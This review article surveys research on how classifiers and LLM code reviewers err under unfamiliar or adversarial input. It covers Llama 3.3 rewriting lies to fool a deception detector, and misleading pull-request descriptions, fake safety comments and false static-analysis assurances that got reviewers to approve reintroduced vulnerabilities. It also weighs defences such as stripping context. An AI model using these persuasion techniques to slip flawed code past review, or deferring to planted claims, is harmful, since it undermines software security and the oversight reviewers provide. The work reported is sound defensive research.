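| 100% | 95% | 0.2% | 95% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 1% | 81% | 19% |
| 25% | 19% | 2% | 68% | 32% |
| 0% | 5% | 5% | 50% | 50% |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the first model never raises a false alarm, but it misses the typical positive case once the model has lost more than half the signal. With 25% of the signal left, it still scores the positive case well above the negative one, so a lower cut-off would catch it, but no cut-off would help once the signal is gone.

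The balanced model stays on the correct side of the cut-off for longer, but its probabilities bunch around 0.5, where small disturbances determine the answer. If it ends up flagging half of all cases at random, then among 1,000 unfamiliar cases with 50 positives, it misses 25 and raises 475 false alarms. The first model raises no false alarms but misses all 50 positives, and its accuracy is still 95%. A slight remaining bias could also make the balanced model give nearly every case the same answer.

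This example goes beyond what Kang and colleagues tested. Two of their main datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, have classes of equal or nearly equal size, so predictions that drift toward the training frequencies look the same as predictions that become evenly spread across classes. Their evidence for text is also limited, because it comes from one collection of Amazon reviews and the unfamiliar test set contained only reviews the model had misclassified, which it was probably less sure about anyway. Models that predict a number together with its uncertainty provide better evidence that the networks do more than produce weaker outputs. Their predicted uncertainty grew on unfamiliar inputs, as it should if they revert to the best constant guess.

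### A cautious default

The best constant guess depends on the loss, so a developer can choose a loss that makes that guess cautious. Kang and colleagues demonstrated this by training a network to predict the reward for each possible action in a task where a correct label earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining earned 0. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same label earns an average of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points. This is worse than abstaining, so a network whose predictions drift towards these averages will abstain.

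In tests by Kang and colleagues, the reward-predicting networks abstained more often as the images became less familiar. Ordinary classifiers, which had no rule for abstaining, did about as well on familiar images but earned much less reward on unfamiliar ones. This comparison somewhat favours the new loss, because a developer could also tell an ordinary classifier to abstain unless a label's probability is above 80%, the level above which choosing a label is better than abstaining under these rewards. The researchers used such a rule as their upper benchmark, after using labelled unfamiliar images to correct the classifier's probabilities. Developers seldom have such examples in advance, and the reward-predicting network did not need them.

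### When networks extrapolate differently

The drift has known exceptions. Kang and colleagues found that attacking images of handwritten digits moved predictions away from the constant guess, because the attack strengthened the internal signal instead of weakening it. A classifier can therefore err in one direction on blurred images and in another under attack.

Unfamiliar noise can also strengthen the signal. A network that estimated age from photographs drifted towards the constant guess for blurred faces, but gave higher ages for faces with speckled noise. The researchers suspect it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. The COVID-19 networks are another apparent exception, because random noise moved them towards COVID-19, the rarest training label, whereas drift to the training frequencies would favour the common labels. Balancing the classes during training could have removed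 the bias towards common labels, but would not by itself create one towards COVID-19.

How a network behaves far from its training data also depends on its type. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues explain in *Exactness at Inference* (2026) that convergence to a constant is typical when the inputs have many dimensions and the design keeps the outputs or internal signals within bounds. A network that predicts an unbounded number from a few inputs, without such limits, tends to extrapolate in a straight line. If it learns x² from values between −3 and 3, its slope at the upper edge is about 6, so at x = 6 it predicts about 27 instead of 36, and the error grows farther from the training range. If the true relationship is itself a straight line, this extrapolation can be correct even far outside the training data.

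### Making lies look true and truths look false

The X-ray tests mostly varied the network, whereas Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) tested different attackers against a single lie detector in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*. The detector was a text classifier trained on true and invented accounts of personal events, and it was 78% accurate on new ones. Human volunteers and the language model Llama 3.3 rewrote statements to reverse its verdict while keeping their meaning. They had up to ten attempts and saw the detector's verdict and confidence after each one.

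| Attacker | Lies that passed as true | Truths flagged as lies |
|---|---|---|
| People | 52.7% | 52.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 90.6% | 4.2% |

People caused false clearances and false alarms about equally often, while Llama caused almost only false clearances. The starting points were comparable because the researchers used only statements that the detector had classified correctly with at least 80% confidence.

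Accuracy after the attacks was nearly the same, at 48% for people's rewrites and 46% for Llama's, but the AUC differed. The AUC is the chance that the detector rates a random truth as more truthful than a random lie. It was 0.59 after people's rewrites, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, and 0.77 after Llama's. Llama's attack therefore left more of the ranking intact, and a stricter standard for "true" would catch more of the lies. The paper compares these figures with an AUC of 0.86 before the attacks, which comes from the full test set. The statements selected for the attacks must have started at 1.0, since the detector had classified them all correctly, so both attacks lowered the AUC by more than the comparison suggests.

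Pfründer and colleagues examined the wording to find the cause. People added concrete, sensory detail and cut words about thinking when they wanted a lie to sound true, and did the opposite when they wanted a truth to sound false. Llama added signs of truthfulness in both cases. The researchers suggest that training for honesty and helpfulness left it without a usable model of how deceptive writing looks, but they did not test this explanation by comparing it with a version from before that training.

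They also offer an explanation based on the detector. According to truth-default theory, people assume that a statement is true unless something in it arouses suspicion. A detector trained to find signs of lying could similarly label a text true when those signs are missing. A full rewrite can remove many signs at once, whereas making a truth look false requires adding convincing ones. Lies would then be the easier class to attack, an example of class-wise weakness.

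A control experiment supports part of this account. Llama paraphrased each statement once, without being told about lies or detection. This alone made 35.4% of lies pass as true but only 0.8% of truths look false. When told to deceive the detector, Llama succeeded with 53.8% of lies on its first attempt and with none of the truths. The experiment used only statements that the detector had classified confidently, so regression to the mean would probably make the detector somewhat less confident on any second reading. But the truths were selected the same way and their classifications hardly changed, so this is unlikely to explain much of the gap between lies and truths.

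### What the classifier and the attacker each contribute

The lean depends on how Llama's writing habits change the features that the detector treats as signs of truth. Those habits moved the features in one direction even in the plain paraphrases, which had no target. If the detector's default to "true" were enough to cause the lean, people should also have found lies much easier to disguise than truths, but their success rates for the two differed by half a percentage point.

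The evidence covers one detector and one language model, which the researchers chose as the most effective of three. They also excluded the 70 human rewrites that raters judged least faithful to the original events, which may have affected people's success rates. A different detector might treat Llama's style as a sign of lying, just as the same kind of attack led VGG16 to label X-rays "pneumonia" and VGG19 to label them "normal".

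When inputs are unfamiliar but there is no attacker, the direction of the errors depends more on the classifier, because its training data and loss set the default it tends to return to. Under attack, a test with a single attacker can't show which way the classifier itself leans. Testing this lie detector only with human rewrites would have shown no lean, while testing it only with Llama would have suggested that it almost never mistakes truthful people for liars.

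## Code reviewers told that code is safe or dangerous

Programmers usually propose a change to shared software in a pull request, which contains the changed lines of code, a title, a description and short notes called commit messages. An automated reviewer gives this material to a language model, which lists problems and recommends accepting or rejecting the change. Some reviewers are agents that can also search the rest of the project and its history.

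The text that accompanies a code change helps a reviewer understand what the change is for, but the person whose work is under review writes that text. PR-Agent, an open-source review tool, puts the contributor's title, branch name and description in the same message as the code. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) found that models' verdicts on identical code were highly sensitive to cues in the prompt.

### Told that the code has no bugs

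In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) asked six models to judge 247 files with a known vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could exploit) and 250 files in which developers had fixed one. Each model judged every file under five versions of the instructions, for 14,910 queries in all. One version was neutral, one suggested that the code was secure, and one suggested that it was vulnerable. The other two firmly stated one or the other and also named a type of flaw.

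The firm assurance had these effects, with d' and c calculated from the published rates:

| Model (neutral → told the code is secure) | Vulnerable files flagged | Fixed files flagged | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% → 3.6% | 96.8% → 2.0% | 0.06 → 0.26 | −1.88 → 1.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% → 8.5% | 68.4% → 5.2% | 0.00 → 0.25 | −0.48 → 1.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% → 53.8% | 95.2% → 49.2% | 0.19 → 0.12 | −1.76 → −0.04 |
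| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% → 75.5% | 95.7% → 54.9% | 0.23 → 0.57 | −1.83 → −0.41 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% → 79.4% | 92.8% → 66.4% | 0.23 → 0.40 | −1.58 → −0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% → 88.8% | 88.0% → 71.2% | 0.54 → 0.66 | −1.45 → −0.89 |

GPT-4o-mini's detection rate fell sharply after it was told the code was safe, but it could barely tell vulnerable files from fixed ones even before that. It flagged nearly every file under neutral instructions and passed nearly every file after the assurance, and its accuracy was about 50% both times. The small rise in d' comes from the model flagging nine vulnerable files and five fixed ones, a difference well within chance. The criterion moved by 3.8 standard deviations. It moved in the same direction in all six models, and least in Claude Opus 4.5.

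The labels make these models look worse at telling flawed files from fixed ones than they were. Half the files had more than 700 lines, and the typical fix changed about five, so a "fixed" file could easily contain another flaw. Alexopoulos and colleagues checked 240 alerts on fixed files and found that a quarter pointed to real bugs. For Opus 4.5, the share was 57.5%.

Even when the models correctly flagged a vulnerable file, they often named a problem unrelated to the known flaw. With neutral instructions, this happened in 46% of Opus 4.5's detections and 71% of Haiku's. The assurance raised the share of detections that named the real flaw from 42.4% to 58.5% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 54.0% to 61.5% for Opus 4.5. Multiplied by the detection rates, these shares imply that Sonnet identified the real flaw in about 41% of vulnerable files without the assurance and 44% with it, while Opus did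 so in about 52% and 55%. With the assurance, the two newer models therefore flagged fewer files but found no fewer of the known flaws. The assurance may even have helped, since it named a type of flaw to look for.

Telling the models that the code was vulnerable had little effect, mostly because five of the six already flagged at least 88% of the fixed files. GPT-4o-mini's false-alarm rate could have risen by only 3.2 points. Haiku started lower, flagging 68.4% of both the vulnerable and the fixed files. A firm claim of a bug raised those rates to 83.4% and 82.0%, a criterion shift of about 0.5, compared with 2.0 for the firm assurance. This suggests that Haiku, at least, was swayed more by assurances than by warnings. But its response was erratic, because a hint that the code might have bugs made it flag fewer files of both kinds.

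### Authors, consequences and earlier verdicts

The instructions in that experiment came from whoever runs the reviewer. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested milder context of the kind that often accompanies code. Eight models judged 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and 435 harmless counterparts. The researchers varied the author's reputation, the framing of the task and the result of an earlier check. They worded each of these in two ways, and each wording had a reassuring and an alarming version.

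Comparing both versions with a neutral prompt shows whether a cue suppresses detection or inflates it. The table gives the change in the share of vulnerable functions flagged, in percentage points, averaged over the eight models:

| Reassuring version / alarming version | Reassuring | Alarming |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a principal security engineer / a new junior developer | −3.9 | +7.4 |
| Written by a long-time contributor / a first-time contributor | −0.9 | +14.4 |
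| False alarms cause delays / missed flaws cause breaches | −25.4 | −0.2 |
| Verify that the code follows security guidelines / find violations | −3.5 | +16.1 |
| Earlier analysis marked it "safe" / "vulnerable" | −9.5 | +5.1 |
| It passed / did not pass earlier security checks | −5.4 | +6.6 |

The reminder about delays lowered detection in every model, while the warning about breaches had almost no effect. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that models already associate security review with preventing breaches, so the warning adds little. Asking for violations raised detection a lot, while the reassuring version lowered it only a little. Whether these models were easier to reassure or to alarm therefore depended on the wording.

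The averages also combine very different responses. For both LLaMA models, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Small 3, detection fell by 7 to 18 points when the security engineer was named as the author and rose by only 3 to 6 points when the junior developer was named. Naming the expert therefore affected these four models more than naming the beginner. Qwen3 Coder flagged more functions when either author was named than when none was.

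GPT 5.2's verdicts sometimes moved in the opposite direction to the cue. It flagged 94.0% of the vulnerable functions when the security engineer had supposedly written them and 89.6% when the junior developer had. In nine cases it flagged a flawed function only when it was attributed to the engineer, but it correctly identified the flaw in only two of them. An earlier verdict of "vulnerable" also lowered its detection rate from 90.1% to 81.1% and its false alarm rate from 86.0% to 77.7%.

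Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed almost no net response to the same two authors on C and C++ code. It flagged 12 vulnerable functions only when the junior author was listed and 15 only when the engineer was. Shahriar and colleagues interpret this as two opposing effects canceling out, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain it. The reversal was clearer in other languages, where Claude's detection rate was 9.7 points higher in Java and 5.5 points higher in Python when the engineer was the author. Claude showed no reversal in response to earlier verdicts. Its detection rate on C and C++ code was 28 points higher when the code was marked "vulnerable" instead of "safe".

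Across all models and cues, detections and false alarms rose and fell together, with a one-point difference in detection between the two versions of a cue accompanied by a 0.99-point difference in false alarms. Precision, the share of flagged functions that really were vulnerable, stayed between 0.49 and 0.55 for the author and earlier-verdict cues and varied somewhat more for task framing. Shahriar and colleagues compare the cues to a volume knob because they make a model more likely to flag code without making it better at finding flaws.

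The comparison is fair, but even with neutral prompts the models could barely tell vulnerable functions from safe ones. Half the functions were vulnerable, so random flagging would achieve a precision of 0.5. With neutral prompts, sensitivity (d') ranged from about −0.1 to 0.5. Detections and false alarms therefore had to rise and fall nearly together, as helpful and harmful compliance did on Kim and Flanigan's moral questions. The result can't show whether the same cues would reduce a good detector's sensitivity.

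Detections and false alarms could rise together even if the models were reasoning well. A reviewer with good reason to think a flaw more likely should accept weaker evidence of one, which raises both. Shahriar and colleagues argue instead that a model using the context sensibly would examine suspicious code more closely, and that doing the same with harmless code should not produce more alarms. The cues were misleading in this case because the researchers attached them to vulnerable and harmless code alike.

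### Asking for explanations and fixes

Ordinary review instructions can push models towards false alarms without mentioning danger. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether short programs met their written requirements. With one prompt, the models had to answer only yes or no. With another, they also had to give an explanation, and with the longest, they had to explain and fix the code if they answered no.

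On MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, GPT-4o rejected 35.9% of the correct programs with the shortest prompt, 74.1% when it had to explain its verdict and 87.9% when it also had to offer a fix. Its acceptance of faulty programs fell from 3.7% with the shortest prompt to zero with the explanation prompt. Between those two prompts, the criterion moves from about −0.7 to −1.9, while d' stays above 2. (Both values for the explanation prompt depend on the correction for a rate of zero.) GPT-4o could tell faulty programs from correct ones, and asking for an explanation mostly made it more likely to reject programs.

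The longest prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the model could not use the explanation to reach its verdict. It also asked for further work only if the model found a fault, which may have implied that faults were expected. The effect was weaker in other models, and it was reversed in Mistral Small 3.1 on another set of problems. When that model had to explain its verdict, it rejected fewer correct programs and accepted more faulty ones.

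### Thirty-three known flaws in working review tools

Alexopoulos and colleagues also tested two review tools that software projects use, Claude Code and CodeRabbit. They made private copies of 20 projects and submitted pull requests that would bring back 33 publicly known flaws. With a bland description, the tools rejected 29 of the 33. Three of the other four passed because of a bug in CodeRabbit's system.

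The researchers tried stock reassurances in 264 tests, using combinations of claims about the author's expertise, the correctness of the code and the purpose of the change. Only one previously rejected request passed, and the tool rejected it in all five repeat reviews.

Some of these claims made the tools more suspicious. Claude Code pointed out that one change contradicted its stated purpose, and it treated a code comment claiming security credentials as a warning sign in itself. It accepted one of the 33 changes when the description was bland, but rejected the same change when the description falsely presented it as a security improvement. The reviewer could check simple claims against the code and see that they were false.

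Tailored arguments were far more effective. A language model wrote a technical case for each change and could revise it up to ten times after a rejection. Fifteen of the 33 requests passed at the first attempt and 32 passed eventually. Four had needed no persuasion, so the arguments overturned 28 of 29 rejections. The remaining change contained a well-known dangerous command, which CodeRabbit flagged every time.

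Part of this success comes from having several tries. When the researchers submitted the successful requests for five more reviews each, Claude Code accepted them 76% of the time and CodeRabbit 66%. But the bland versions succeeded far less often when resubmitted the same number of times, so the arguments also mattered. An attacker needs only one acceptance. The test can't show whether the tools lean towards false clearances, because nobody tried equally hard to make them reject sound changes.

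*SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence that reviewers are weakest against claims they cannot check. Eight review agents judged about 1,000 pull requests that reintroduced known flaws under 15 kinds of description. Claims that colleagues had already approved the change, or that other software required it, were among the most successful, and the weaker agents rejected fewer than 35% of these requests. Agents more often caught claims that the changed lines disproved, such as a mention of new tests that weren't there. The agent GLM-5 accepted some changes because of a supposed earlier approval, but rejected the same code more than 80% of the time under other descriptions.

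Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were the most robust agents. The gap between them and the weakest may be slightly exaggerated, because Melo and colleagues kept only requests that had already fooled Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4-nano, two of the eight models tested. The benchmark also contains no changes that should be accepted, so an agent that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

### Comments that fail to persuade

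False reassurance inside the code itself has had much less effect. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, added comments to 100 short vulnerable programs, claiming for instance that a security team had already approved the code. None of the eight models showed a statistically significant change in detection. Detection fell from 95% to 94% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 93.0% to 91.9% for GPT-5.2, and stayed at 91.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The five commercial models together had 14 new misses and 13 new detections when the comments were added. More elaborate comments, tested on 30 of the programs, were no more effective at misleading the models.

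This is consistent with the failure of stock claims against Claude Code and CodeRabbit. A modest criterion shift would also produce this result on easy cases. Each program had 15 to 60 lines and a single flaw that conventional analysis software could find, so the evidence was usually strong enough to outweigh a small shift. The prompt also asked specifically for vulnerabilities, whereas Melo and colleagues used a general review prompt that never mentioned security.

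The test may have missed some harm for two reasons. First, Thornton counted a flaw as detected if the reply contained a keyword such as the flaw's name, so a model that repeated a comment's assurance that there was "no injection risk" could get credit for detecting the flaw. This error can't cancel out between the two conditions, as Thornton argues scoring errors do, because only the commented version contains the assurance. A check of 14 replies to the elaborate comments found one that repeated the assurance in this way. Second, the three open-weight models each changed their verdicts on 22 to 29 programs. These changes were roughly balanced, but there were so many that a true loss of several points could easily go unnoticed.

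The internet company Cloudflare tested how the number of false safety notices in code affects detection. In *Adversarial deception* (2026), seven models judged 100 malicious or abusive scripts containing these notices. Twenty notices cut one cheaper model's detection rate from 90% to 67%. A thousand raised another's to 91%, apparently because the repetition looked suspicious.

Cloudflare also reports that average detection fell from 67.3% to 53.3% when the notices made up less than 1% of a file, and reached 99% when they made up more than a quarter. File size could explain much of this difference, because the same notices fill a larger share of a small file. With or without notices, the models caught nearly all malicious scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 12–18% of those over 3 megabytes.

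### Removing the surrounding text

The obvious defence against a misleading description is to withhold it. Alexopoulos and colleagues removed the descriptions from the 32 successful pull requests, and the tools stopped approving 16 of them. Removing the commit messages and code comments as well restored detection in another 12. The remaining four were the ones that had passed with a bland description, so the defence reversed every approval gained by persuasion. Removing the description alone worked for 12 of Claude Code's 17 cases but only 4 of CodeRabbit's 15, which suggests that CodeRabbit relied more on the messages and comments.

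Telling the model to ignore the text is less reliable. Shahriar and colleagues combined all three of their cues in forged pull-request details, which made LLaMA 3.3 drop 97% of its correct detections and Claude Sonnet 4.6 drop 16%. Some of these losses would probably have occurred on any second review. When the researchers warned the models that everything around the code might be inaccurate or hostile, the loss fell from 45% to 6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only from 93% to 88% for LLaMA 4, and it rose from 16% to 25% for Claude. In Thornton's test, a similar warning cut the new misses from 14 to 4.

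Removing descriptions and comments can also make reviews worse, an effect these experiments barely measured. Descriptions explain why a change is needed and what it assumes, and without them a reviewer may reject sound work. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested the defence only on harmful changes, so its effect on false alarms is unknown. Removal can also reduce detection. When Thornton stripped the comments, DeepSeek's detection rate fell from 93% to 89%, the same rate as for code that never had comments. Cloudflare nevertheless recommends stripping comments before analysis.

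As a compromise, Shahriar and colleagues propose that the reviewer judge security without the description, then use the description to check whether the code does what its author intended. Nobody has tested this yet. Thornton got the highest detection rate, 96.9%, by giving models the findings of conventional analysis software to verify, but the test favoured this method because such software could find every flaw in the set.

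### Attack success split by direction

Most of these attacks aimed only at false clearances. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The One-Pixel of Reasoning*, also tried to cause false alarms. Eighteen models judged 500 vulnerable and 500 harmless functions. Whenever a model was right, the researchers added a one-sentence analyst's note meant to be accurate but suggest the wrong conclusion. They tried up to ten notes per function and counted the attack as a success if any note reversed the verdict.

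The pooled success rates conceal very different results:

| Model | Pooled success | Vulnerable code passed as safe | Harmless code flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 39.8% | 94.6% of 56 | 33.5% of 484 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 51.2% | 92.6% of 27 | 48.9% of 493 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.6% | 37.9% of 301 | 35.6% of 388 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 57.6% | 73.5% of 279 | 47.2% of 428 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.4% | 100% of 31 | 91.9% of 470 |
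| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 92.5% | 90.1% of 406 | 100% of 124 |

The attack removed nearly all of GPT-4.1-mini's correct warnings and little more than a third of GPT-5.4's, although the two models look about equally robust in the pooled column. GPT-4.1-mini's pooled figure mostly reflects harmless functions, because the model recognised only 56 of the 500 vulnerable ones before the attack. Each of its correct warnings was almost three times as likely to be reversed as each correct clearance, even though the notes caused fewer false clearances (53) than false alarms (162).

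Whether a model's warnings or its clearances were easier to reverse depended largely on which verdict it leaned towards beforehand. In 15 of the 18 models, notes more often reversed the kind of correct verdict that the model gave less often. For example, notes easily reversed the few warnings from GPT-4.1-mini and the clearances from DeepSeek-R1-7B, which flagged most functions. A cut-off set far to one side would produce this pattern, because the few cases beyond it tend to lie close to it, where a small push can reverse the verdict.

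Even notes that weren't misleading reversed some verdicts. In a separate test on 100 functions that GPT-5.6-luna had judged correctly, at least one of three misleading notes reversed the verdict in 37 cases. Notes that only restated a detail of the code did so in 28. Hu and colleagues don't break these reversals down by direction, so we can't tell whether an uninformative note makes the model more likely to clear code or to flag it.

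## False assurances and false alarms from analysis tools

Liu and Gao gave models notes about code, written in the style of a static analysis tool. Even an uninformative note can reverse a model's verdict, so they compared false notes with true ones about the same operations. False assurances misled the models more than false alarms did.

### What static analysis tools report

Static analysis examines source code without running it. Many tools use rules to search the code for risky patterns and report each match as an alert. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, report that false alarms are common because a rule matches its pattern whether or not the pattern is harmful in context. The tools also miss most flaws in a program's logic. On one set of Python tasks, two such tools flagged at most 5.6% of the working but insecure programs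 that AI models had written. On another set, chosen because the tools tend to raise alerts there, they flagged 76–90% of all working programs, and 39–52% of the flagged ones were safe.

An analysis tool can also give guarantees, for example that a function always checks a number before using it. A model that relies on the tool may flag sound code because of a wrong alert or pass faulty code because of a wrong guarantee.

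### Six sets of notes on the same code

Liu and Gao took their functions from PrimeVul, a collection of real flaws that Shahriar and colleagues also used. The functions come in pairs, each containing a vulnerable function and the same function after developers fixed it. For every risky operation, Liu and Gao's own analyser lists the conditions that always hold at that point and any concerns, meaning things the function does not guarantee.

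In one pair, the program uses a number to look up an entry in a table. The vulnerable version rejects numbers above 255 but accepts negative ones, so the true note warns about negative numbers. The false assurance states that line 12 checks for them, although line 12 only ends the function. To make false alarms, Liu and Gao usually added a note to the fixed function raising the concern that the fix had resolved, and deleted any note of the check that contradicted it.

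The main set had 187 pairs, or 374 functions, and each kind of note applied to some or all of them:

| Notes shown to the model | Functions |
|---|---|
| None | 374 |
| All true notes | 374 |
| True notes about the operations that the fix affected | 189 |
| True notes about other operations | 183 |
| False assurances, on vulnerable versions only | 83 |
| False alarms, on fixed versions only | 97 |

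With three further sets, the study covered 916 pairs, 11 model configurations from four companies and 16,572 audits.

In the main comparisons, the true and false notes direct the model to the same part of the same function, so neither the presence of a note nor the place it points to can explain a difference in verdicts. But the false note also supports the opposite verdict. For a vulnerable function, replacing the true note with the false one removes a correct warning and adds a false assurance, so the comparison combines the harm from both changes.

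### Effects on verdicts

Four configurations gave these results on the main set:

| Model | Vulnerable functions detected, true notes → false assurances | Fixed functions cleared, true notes → false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% → 64% | 67% → 79% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% → 90% | 37% → 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% → 83% | 29% → 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% → 87% | 31% → 39% |

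Among the first four configurations, false assurances significantly reduced the detection of flaws only in deepseek-chat. The drop for deepseek-v4-pro was slightly larger but is based on only 29 functions. False alarms did not lower accuracy in any of the four, and they significantly raised it in deepseek-chat and deepseek-flash. Of seven more models, four detected significantly fewer flaws under false assurances. The largest losses were 19 points, for glm-5.2 and kimi-k3. Across all 11 configurations, false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy.

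The size of the loss varies between sets of functions. For deepseek-chat it was 11 points on the main set, 9 on a second and 6 on a third. Only the first was significant by itself. Pooling the three gives a loss of 8 points, from 61% to 53%. The model qwen-plus lost nothing on the main set and 11 points on another.

Part of the drop in deepseek-chat's detection probably comes from losing the correct warning. True notes about the relevant operations raised detection about 6 points above the level without notes, although this gain was not significant. False assurances may therefore have left detection only about 5 points below that level. Liu and Gao also removed every assurance from the notes, including the false ones, and detection did not recover. But when the notes were accurate, removing the assurances lowered detection by 10 points, so losing true assurances may have offset any benefit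 of removing false ones.

### Measuring the pull of each claim

Because of ceiling effects, accuracy can understate deference in a model that leans strongly one way. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each false note moved verdicts towards its own claim, compared with true notes:

Δ(assurance) = P(safe, with false assurances) − P(safe, with true notes)

Δ(alarm) = P(vulnerable, with false alarms) − P(vulnerable, with true notes)

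A = Δ(assurance) − Δ(alarm)

Liu and Gao calculated Δ(assurance) on vulnerable functions and Δ(alarm) on fixed ones. A negative value means the note backfired. The asymmetry, A, is positive if false assurances shift verdicts in their direction more than false alarms do. Ceiling effects still influence the size of A, as they acknowledge.

The researchers devised this measure after seeing the results from the first four configurations, where A averaged +0.13. They then wrote down their prediction and planned analysis before running seven new models. On those models, A averaged +0.16, with a 95% interval from +0.10 to +0.24. False assurances raised the share of "safe" verdicts by 11 points on average, while false alarms lowered the share of "vulnerable" verdicts by 6.

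The asymmetry was positive in six of the seven models, and the interval excluded zero in five. The exception, kimi-k2.6, flagged 79% of functions when given true notes, and neither kind of false note changed that rate. It also gave no verdict in 24 of its 369 answers.

### Searching for the missing check

Liu and Gao call their explanation asymmetric scrutiny. When a tool raises an alarm that a check is missing at a particular place, the model looks for the check, finds it and clears the function, but it stops looking if the tool gives an assurance that the check is there.

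The models' written answers support this account. A simple text search detected deepseek-chat disputing 80% of false alarms and 28% of false assurances, and kimi-k3 disputing 61% and 24%. The search missed some disputes, but AI annotators who read a sample of answers from the three DeepSeek configurations found a similar gap. They estimated that the models rejected 70–81% of false alarms and 43–50% of false assurances.

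The model qwen-plus disputed assurances slightly more often than alarms (45% vs. 36%). When it disputed a false assurance, its verdict was right in 35 of 37 cases, which fits the idea that checking a tool's claims protects a model from being misled by them.

An earlier trial on 30 pairs also fits this pattern. Deepseek-chat judged both versions correctly in 10 pairs without notes, but in only five or six when it had to work through the analyser's notes as a checklist, because it called more functions safe after finishing the list.

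A model might fail to dispute an assurance because it cannot tell that the assurance is false. To test this, Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to check every claim against the code, without judging the function as a whole:

| Claim | Share the model refuted |
|---|---|
| False assurances | 76% of 251 |
| True assurances | 2% of 203 |
| False alarms | 79% of 428 |
| True alarms | 45% of 488 |

The model refuted false assurances and false alarms about equally often, so it could usually recognise a false assurance when asked to check. The rows for true claims show that it separated true from false assurances much better than true from false alarms, because it tended to reject alarms whether they were true or false. If a refutation counts as a flag, d' is about 2.8 for assurances and 0.9 for alarms.

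The test probably overstates how well the model would catch a real tool's mistaken guarantee. The instructions gave an example of a false claim in which "the cited line does not contain the claimed check", as in the line 12 example. A real tool might instead cite a check that exists but is inadequate.

### Why absence is harder to establish

A false assurance is often harder to refute than a false alarm, because refuting it requires showing that no adequate check exists, while finding one check is enough to refute a false alarm. Liu and Gao's results offer weak evidence of this difference. Among 57 pairs with both kinds of false note, deepseek-chat refuted every false alarm in 48 of the fixed functions but every false assurance in only 36 of the vulnerable ones.

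Models have the same difficulty in other tasks. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave them an original document and a copy with parts removed, and they often failed to identify what was missing. The proposed explanation is that a model's attention has nothing to focus on where text has been removed.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested AI judges on clinical notes. They paired each correct note with a flawed copy and counted how often the judge gave the flawed copy a lower score. A judge that guessed would do this half the time. Across eight designs, the judges gave the flawed copy a lower score in 79–94% of pairs when content had been added or altered, but in only 50–63% when content had been omitted.

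Even stronger models can be worse at finding items missing from a list than items wrongly included in it. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models with 7 to 14 billion parameters found wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. For a frontier model the ratio was only about 1.5, but the model restored missing items no more often than it suggested the same kind of addition to lists that were already correct.

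Difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole asymmetry in Liu and Gao's audits. Detection under false assurances did not improve even when they printed the cited line of code next to each claim, which showed that the supposed check wasn't there. The model seems to have needed an instruction to compare each claim with the code.

### Scrutiny or a general willingness to flag

In Shahriar and colleagues' volume-knob account, cues change only how willing a model is to flag code. A false alarm from an analysis tool should therefore make the model flag more code, just as a false assurance makes it flag less.

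With false assurances, deepseek-chat's detection rate fell from 75% to 64%, a shift of roughly 0.3 standard deviations. An equal shift towards flagging with false alarms would have raised the share of fixed functions it flagged from 33% to about 45%, but the share fell to 21%. False alarms could have a weaker effect than false assurances, but even a weak push towards flagging would not reduce flags.

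The sensitivity figures support the same conclusion. Across the two kinds of function, deepseek-chat's d' was about 1.1 with true notes and 1.2 with false notes. It would have fallen to about 0.5 if the model had followed false claims equally in both directions. The criterion moved from −0.1 with true notes to +0.2 with false notes. False notes of both kinds made the model more likely to answer "safe" but no worse at separating vulnerable functions from fixed ones. These figures come from only 83 vulnerable and 67 fixed functions.

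Backfiring alone does not prove that a model has checked a claim. Shahriar and colleagues found that Mistral Small 3 flagged 6.0 points fewer vulnerable functions when told that an earlier analysis had marked the code "vulnerable", and 3.4 points more when told "safe". Milder statements had the usual effect: the model flagged 12.2 points more when told that the code had failed earlier checks, and 9.4 points fewer when told that it had passed. A model that resists every alarm would also resist true ones. In Liu and Gao's audits, true notes on vulnerable functions, which mostly raised concerns, increased detection by 6 points for deepseek-chat and reduced it by 4 for deepseek-flash, but neither change was significant. False alarms cut flags on fixed functions by 12 and 18 points respectively, so the models' response depended at least partly on whether the alarm was true.

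The two accounts may describe different kinds of cue. A claim about a check on line 12 gives the model something specific to look for, whereas a statement that a senior engineer wrote the code, or that a tool marked it "safe", does not. The models in Shahriar and colleagues' study could also barely tell vulnerable functions from safe ones, so checking the code might not have helped them. A better comparison would give the same models both kinds of cue about the same code.

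### Alarms that models wrongly follow or dismiss

Models do not always scrutinise alarms. Lunghi and colleagues gave models alerts while the models were writing code. One rule flags servers that accept connections from any network address, but the task required this. The models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, even though the instructions gave the task priority. The code did contain the flagged setting, so the models could reject the alert only by recognising that the rule did not apply.

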